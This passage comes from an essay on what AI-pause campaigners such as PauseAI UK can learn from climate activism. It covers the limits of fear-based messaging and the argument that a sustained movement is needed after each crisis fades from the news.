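The fourth lesson is that facts and fear did not persuade people, while talk about everyday life did. This matters to anyone giving local talks. However, PauseAI UK's biggest surge in sign-ups followed alarming news and warnings of extinction, so fear evidently moves some people to sign up. The campaigner may still be right that it does not keep them involved.

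The fifth lesson, the only one directly about organising, is that climate campaigners overestimated what a crisis could do. After each flood or heatwave, people were shocked, then a rival explanation appeared, and then the news moved on. The campaigner, drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, argues that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and workable ideas as well as a crisis. AI governance already has plenty of proposals, so the campaigner thinks the missing part is a movement that can keep up the pressure after the news moves on.
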